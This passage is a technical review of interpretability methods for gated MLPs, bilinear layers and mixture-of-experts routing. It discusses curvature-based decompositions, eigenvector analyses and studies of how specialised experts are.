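Once the gate is set, the two value contributions add. The gate contributions combine through Swish, and the result multiplies both values. Computing the interaction matrix for W_up alone would therefore miss the interactions, which are within W_gate and between W_gate and W_up.

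For two inputs, one can separate the gate's effect from the value's exactly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does so for pairs of inputs in small language models. If a neuron has gate g and value v, the change in its output is

Δ(gv) = Δg · v̄ + ḡ · Δv

where Δ is the difference between the two inputs and a bar marks their average. If the gate rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the value from 2 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 6. The gate's share is 1 × 3 = 3, and the value's is 1 × 2 = 2. But if we change the gate first and the value second, the shares are 1 × 2 = 2 and 1.5 × 2 = 3. Both versions are exact, so the finding that the gate did most of the work depends on the convention. The split also doesn't show which weights changed the gate.

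Few parameter decompositions of gated layers have been published. The curvature edits of OLMo-2 split gate and up matrices, but they ranked the pieces of each matrix separately and didn't select pieces for each input. The closest recent work seems to be *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which replaces a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. The paper tests the method on GPT-2 and on Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, and reports smaller circuits than learned sparse replacements gave at the same fidelity. Comparisons with SVD and with random factors suggest that the circuits are smaller because the connections are sparse, not just because the matrix is factorised.

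This is evidence that weight-based units can be useful in much larger models than the one VPD decomposed. It is weaker evidence about gates, because the tests on different sizes of Qwen2.5 decomposed W_down in a middle layer, and W_down acts only after the gate and value have been multiplied. No parameter decomposition with learned importances and adversarial removals appears to cover a full gated MLP yet.

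### Removing the nonlinearity

Another option is to change the layer so that its interactions are easier to write down. A bilinear layer keeps the product in a gated MLP but drops Swish:

MLP(x) = W_down((W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Output k is then

Σ_ij B_kij x_i x_j, with B_kij = Σ_a (W_down)_ka (W_gate)_ai (W_up)_aj

The numbers B_kij form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. It is the same for every input, and the input enters only as the product x_i x_j. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no such tensor exists for a layer with a nonlinear activation function. One can still stack the three weight matrices into a three-index table, but that table doesn't act on the input the way B does.

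For any output direction u, a weighted sum of the tensor's slices gives one symmetric matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx. If x is the sum of two parts, x = a + b, then

xᵀQx = aᵀQa + bᵀQb + 2aᵀQb

The last term is the whole interaction between a and b, and we can read it from the weights. When three or more parts combine, each pair adds one such term, and there are no other interaction terms. But with a ReLU, the interaction between two parts can depend on a third.

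Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split Q into its eigenvectors e_i and eigenvalues λ_i, so that

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_iᵀx)²

Each eigenvector now contributes separately. Suppose an output is x₁x₂, so it is active only when both features are present. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the contributions are ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)². For x = (3, 0), these are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. For x = (3, 2), they are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6.

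### What the eigenvectors found

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this example in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that favour negative words, and it favours positive words instead. The feature's matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Activations estimated from only those two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ones. They chose this circuit by hand, but it shows a useful kind of interaction that a list of active parts would not explain.

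In their language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, estimates from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with most output features, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the correlation depended heavily on training time. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed its reconstruction error. The simplicity therefore depends on the chosen features as well as the layer.

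The evidence from image models is cleaner. In one puzzle, the correct label depended on whether a handwritten digit resembled a particular target image or its negative. The decomposition, which used no data, gave one large positive eigenvalue whose eigenvector matched the target. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear model for this because the method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network. For ordinary digit recognition, they used eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the model misclassify images, which shows that the eigenvectors affect its answers.

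As with the averaged Fisher matrix, the eigenvectors have to be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest sparse coding of the tensor instead. The method also needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In a deep model, that direction usually comes from an autoencoder, so it depends on data.

### The cost of changing the model

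Bilinear layers seem to perform almost as well as gated ones. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained models with 500 million parameters, replacing both the MLPs and softmax attention.

| Model | Comparison | Result for the bilinear version |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 million parameters (Pearce and colleagues) | SwiGLU, same amount of data | Loss of 1.337 against 1.321 |
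| About 30 million parameters (Pearce and colleagues) | SwiGLU, same training time | Loss of 1.337 against 1.336 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters (Pearce and colleagues) | The same model fine-tuned with its gates kept | Loss about 0.05 higher |
| 500 million parameters (*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*) | Standard version, same loss | About 4 percent more batches of data |

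Allowing for the experiment's limitations, Riggs estimates a range from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better. These models are all much smaller than current frontier models, so the difference at that scale is unknown.

The TinyLlama result shows that a trained model can be converted into a bilinear one, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* says bilinear models have to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues wrote the activation function as z · sigmoid(βz) and made it linear by lowering β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of training. After another 280 million tokens, the gap was still shrinking. But the converted model has different weights and a different activation function, so explaining it doesn't necessarily explain the original.

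### From one layer to a whole model

Each stacked bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so four layers give terms with up to 16 factors of the input and ten layers give up to 1,024. A comment under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* warns that expanding a model into such terms would fail because of this growth.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid the expansion when comparing two models. They treat each model as one large tensor and calculate the cosine between the two tensors layer by layer, without writing the tensors out. A cosine of 1 guarantees the models compute the same function, up to a positive factor. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. They could not detect the change by comparing outputs on clean pictures, but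 they could detect it and trace it to the right class by comparing the tensors.

Averages over a dataset tend to hide rare inputs, so a test like this could help with them. But the similarity is also an average, equal to the expected agreement of the two models on random Gaussian inputs. These inputs vary equally in every direction, unlike a language model's activations. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't show whether the remaining difference matters on real text. The largest language model in the experiments had two layers of bilinear attention.

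*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) applies the bilinear form to activations rather than weights. Each feature is the product of two linear functions of the activations, so it can represent curved structure that a single direction can't. The method extends activation methods but doesn't explain how a gated layer's weights combine.

Some of the bilinear analysis may carry over to ordinary gated models. *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions* connects Llama's MLPs to SPD's architecture and, in an appendix, interprets SwiGLU as the SPD counterpart of a bilinear layer. Because Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), a SwiGLU neuron equals a bilinear neuron multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and that number looks like an ablation mask.

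The sigmoid's value isn't an importance in SPD's sense, though. In the earlier example of a gated neuron with the value 3, at z = −4 the sigmoid is about 0.018, the real output is about −0.22, and the bilinear output is −12. SPD requires that a part with an importance of 0.018 can return to full strength without changing the result. Here, that would change the output from −0.22 to −12. At z = +4, the bilinear output of 12 is close to the real one, so the bilinear description is good when the gate is wide open but poor when it is nearly closed.

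## Handling expert routing

An expert that the router doesn't choose contributes exactly nothing, whereas a nearly closed gate still lets a little of a neuron's value through. Averages over tokens can therefore mislead more about experts than about neurons. Part of this error is easy to correct because the router's choices show which tokens each expert handled.

### What routing does to averaged curvature

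A token that skips an expert adds nothing to the gradient of that expert's weights. If each token counts as one sample, as in the K-FAC calculation for OLMo-2, the expert's block of the Fisher matrix is

F_e = p_e · F_e|routed

where p_e is the share of tokens that use expert e, and F_e|routed is the average over those tokens only. If a router picks 8 of 128 experts and spreads the tokens evenly, p_e is 8/128, or 0.0625, for every expert. The experts then look 16 times flatter than they are on the tokens they serve. Their order stays the same, but they all drop relative to attention weights, which serve every token.

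Uneven usage also changes how directions in different experts rank against each other. Suppose a direction in expert A has a curvature of 0.4 on the 25 percent of tokens that use A, and a direction in expert B has a curvature of 5 on the 1 percent that use B. Averaged over all tokens, the curvatures are 0.1 and 0.05, so deleting directions by a single ranking across experts would remove B's first, although its curvature is 12.5 times as large on the tokens that use it. Dividing each block by p_e, or averaging only over the routed tokens, restores 0.4 and 5.

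With K-FAC, the size of the distortion depends on how the software counts tokens that skip the expert. If they count as zeros in both the activation average and the gradient average, the product contains a factor of p_e², which is about 0.004 in the 8-of-128 case. If both averages cover only the tokens that reached the expert, the product doesn't depend on how often the expert is used. Two implementations of K-FAC could therefore rank the same weights differently.

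Methods for compressing these models differ in whether an expert's score depends on how often it is used. *Less is MoE* (2026) averages squared gradients over all calibration samples (the texts used for the measurement), so usage affects the score. *MoPEQ* (2025) notes that a highly sensitive expert may be used rarely, then multiplies sensitivity by usage. Because it first rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1, the least-used expert scores zero however sensitive it is. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, instead average an expert's contribution only over the tokens that were routed to it, so an expert doesn't rank low just because it is rarely used. They report that deleting half of the experts in two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, reduced accuracy on code generation by at most 2 percent. Counting usage suits compression, as averaging does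 in general, but it doesn't suit explaining the model's computation on a token that did use the expert.

Conditioning on routing can't make up for missing data. According to *HodgeCover* (2026), some experts in Qwen layers with many experts receive no calibration tokens. In a sample of 20 million tokens, an expert used once in 100,000 would receive 200. If its input has 1,000 dimensions, at least 800 directions would then look flat only because none of the 200 inputs had a component along them. Conditioning also has to be done per token. With even, random routing to 8 of 128 experts, a 100-token prompt has a 99.8 percent chance of using any given expert at least once, so grouping whole prompts by the experts they use would barely distinguish them.

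Lasby and colleagues also analyse a version of the averaging problem that arises when two experts are merged into one. Suppose the experts' router weights always sum to 1 and their outputs differ by 10. The first expert gets a weight of 0.9 on half the tokens and 0.1 on the other half. The best fixed mixture is half of each, which leaves a squared error of (0.4 × 10)², or 16, on every token. This assumes that averaging the experts' parameters also averages their outputs, which is only approximately true, but it shows why one fixed matrix can't replace a mixture that the router keeps changing.

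### When a small change swaps experts

According to *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), the router keeps choosing the same experts if every router score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected one. Suppose the router picks two experts and the top three scores are 3, 2 and 1.98. Changes below 0.01 leave the choice the same, but slightly larger ones can replace the second expert with the third. Curvature at the trained weights doesn't reflect how close the router is to this swap, as with any hard switch.

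Exact ties have probability zero, but *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that tiny perturbations can switch the experts for inputs near a tie. Across many tokens, these switches can matter more than the smooth changes that curvature measures. Suppose moving the router's weights by ε swaps an expert on a share ε of the tokens, and each swap changes the output by a squared distance of 1. The swaps then add ε to the average squared change in output, while a smooth effect with a curvature of 2 adds ½ × 2 × ε² = ε². For ε = 0.01, the swaps add 0.01 and the smooth effect adds 0.0001, but local curvature predicts only the smooth effect. The real ratio depends on how many tokens lie near a tie, which has to be measured for each model.

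Expert swaps are common enough to cause problems for engineers. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models after their initial training, explains that small numerical differences can make the same weights send a token to experts 2 and 7 in the software that generates text but to experts 2 and 8 in the software that trains the model. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) fixes this mismatch by recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them in training, while still recalculating their router weights.

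The same technique would help to test a decomposition. One can run an edited model twice, first with the recorded experts and then with the router selecting experts as usual, and attribute the difference between the two runs to changes in which experts were selected.

### What the router makes visible

Routing also removes some of the work of selecting components for each input. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, the router's choices record exactly which experts ran at each position. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of 128 experts, so this record can hold up to 40 bits per layer for every token, and no predictor has to be trained to produce it. Removing any combination of the experts that a position skipped can't change the computation at that position, so this part of the selection passes even a worst-case search over combinations. The selections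 learned for the 67-million-parameter model did not pass such a search.

The record of which experts were chosen doesn't show which weights inside them mattered, though. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a chosen expert's output can be close to zero, so they measure its contribution as the router weight times the length of its output vector. The record also applies to only one position at a time, but a prediction can draw, through attention, on earlier positions that used other experts. Removing an expert from the whole prompt may therefore change the prediction at a position where the router didn't choose it.

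A router's choice of expert is easier to explain than an attention pattern. A router score is usually a linear function of the activations at one position, so it splits exactly into contributions from single directions rather than query-key pairs. As with attention, explaining the outcome also requires the competing scores.

### Whether experts are good units

An exact list of experts is most useful if each expert does one recognisable job. Herbst and colleagues argue that most do. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, and found that single neurons inside experts detected the concepts better than single neurons in dense models. This was true even when comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total number of weights. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they took the best expert for each concept and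 tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

A language model then labeled each expert from the 20 passages where its contribution was largest. A second language model used the label to try to tell ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it wasn't. In the three models tested, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was above 0.8 for most experts. Many labels described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

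The labels were checked with new prompts written for 30 experts in OLMoE. On its own prompts, an expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the expected word, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this mostly shows that the router chose it. The router skipped the expert on 80 percent of prompts written for other experts, which is less than the 87.5 percent expected by chance. The useful finding is that the router consistently chose the expert on prompts written for it. No expert was removed to see what the model could no longer do.

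In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) dispute the high scores because always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 on a test with ten positive and ten negative passages. They used 15 positives and 85 negatives, which is closer to how often an expert runs, and required a stricter match between label and passage.

| Basis of the explanation | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features that predict routing (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
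| Passages with the largest contributions (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Lasy and colleagues also took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for 20 random features. One expert responded to C/C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated specialities can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. They assume that the features of an expert with one domain would all fall into a single cluster. This is too strict, since a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover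 several clusters, but the averages are still closer to the random value than to one.

The two studies may describe different parts of an expert's computation. Herbst and colleagues based their labels on the largest contributions, which could share a theme that the expert's ordinary tokens lack. Averaged curvature also includes the ordinary tokens, so it would mix the specialities within one expert even after conditioning on routing.

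Experiments on toy models also suggest that experts reduce superposition without eliminating it. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features. With the total number of weights held constant, networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, but some features still overlapped within an expert. The dense network reconstructed the features more accurately, though its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

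Researchers also disagree about whether the same few experts handle most of the computation on every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on exam questions from nine domains in *The Illusion of Specialization*. The sets of top experts for different domains overlapped with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87, compared with about 0.07 expected for two random sets of 8 experts from 64. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received between 30 and 70.5 percent of the total router weight.

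Wang and colleagues, however, recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and the ends of multiple-choice questions may look alike whatever the subject. A check on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite, again found small dominant groups of experts, with 12 to 66 percent of the router weight. Suppressing the dominant experts in a single layer of that model cut its accuracy from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to more than a third. These experts clearly matter, but they were not compared with other experts used equally often.

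Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a different result in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution, including the router weight, and kept the top 6.25 percent in each layer for each domain of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Some experts contained disproportionately many of the neurons selected for only one domain. These experts' share of tokens was higher in their own domain than in others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 13.5 in OLMoE. Zhou and colleagues counted routing over whole texts instead of last tokens, which probably explains part of the difference from Wang and colleagues'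 result.

Their results also show how usage affects the score in real models. The score adds up contributions over tokens, so neurons in experts that receive more tokens tend to score higher. An expert's excess of neurons for a domain had a median correlation of 0.37 to 0.67 with the router's tendency to send it tokens from that domain. After they divided each score by the number of tokens the expert received, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. How often experts ran therefore explained much, but not all, of the apparent link between neurons and routing.

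On this evidence, experts are a useful first subdivision of the weights, but an expert is unlikely to correspond to a single mechanism. It may contain several unrelated mechanisms, and the neurons that matter for one domain are spread over many experts.

### What a decomposition of such a model would need

We have found no published work that decomposes a mixture-of-experts model into parameter components or splits its weights by curvature, though unpublished attempts may exist. The closest work is on compression. *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) uses second derivatives of the loss with respect to a mask over whole experts, and *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) measures how experts' outputs interact when the experts run together. Both methods help decide which experts to keep, but neither divides the weights inside an expert.

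The simplest test would be to compute K-FAC curvature for each expert over its own tokens, then delete the same number of components according to two rankings, one that includes how often each expert is used and one that doesn't. Measuring the loss separately on tokens routed to rarely used experts would show how much damage the usage factor does in practice.

Learned importances would be harder to adapt. Bushnaq and colleagues' predictor would need a way to represent missing activations, because nothing enters W_down for an expert that didn't run. OLMoE is an obvious model to try because so many of these studies used it, but it has about 100 times as many weights as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It has 3,072 expert matrices (three for each of 64 experts in each of 16 layers), compared with 24 matrices in total in their model. Starting with a small mixture-of-experts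 model trained for the purpose would take less compute.

The rule for counting live subcomponents would also need to change. It counts a subcomponent as live if its average importance is above one in a million. If an expert runs on one token in 100,000, and a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 5 percent of those tokens and 0 everywhere else, its average importance is 0.0000005 and the rule would discard it. Averaging only over the tokens the expert runs on would give 0.05, so the subcomponent would be kept.

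Masks in earlier layers would change the router's input and could change which experts it picks, so the test should use both the recorded routes and the routes the router chooses with the masks applied. An unmasked run on different software would show how many expert swaps come from numerical noise alone. The search for harmful masks follows a gradient, which doesn't reflect how close the router is to swapping experts, so the search should also try masks directly on tokens whose router scores are nearly tied.

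A mechanism that several experts share would appear as a separate subcomponent in each. If those experts rarely run on the same token, grouping by coactivation would not put the subcomponents together, and the same could happen with query-key pairs. Finding the shared mechanism would require comparing what the subcomponents read and write, then removing them from all the experts at once.
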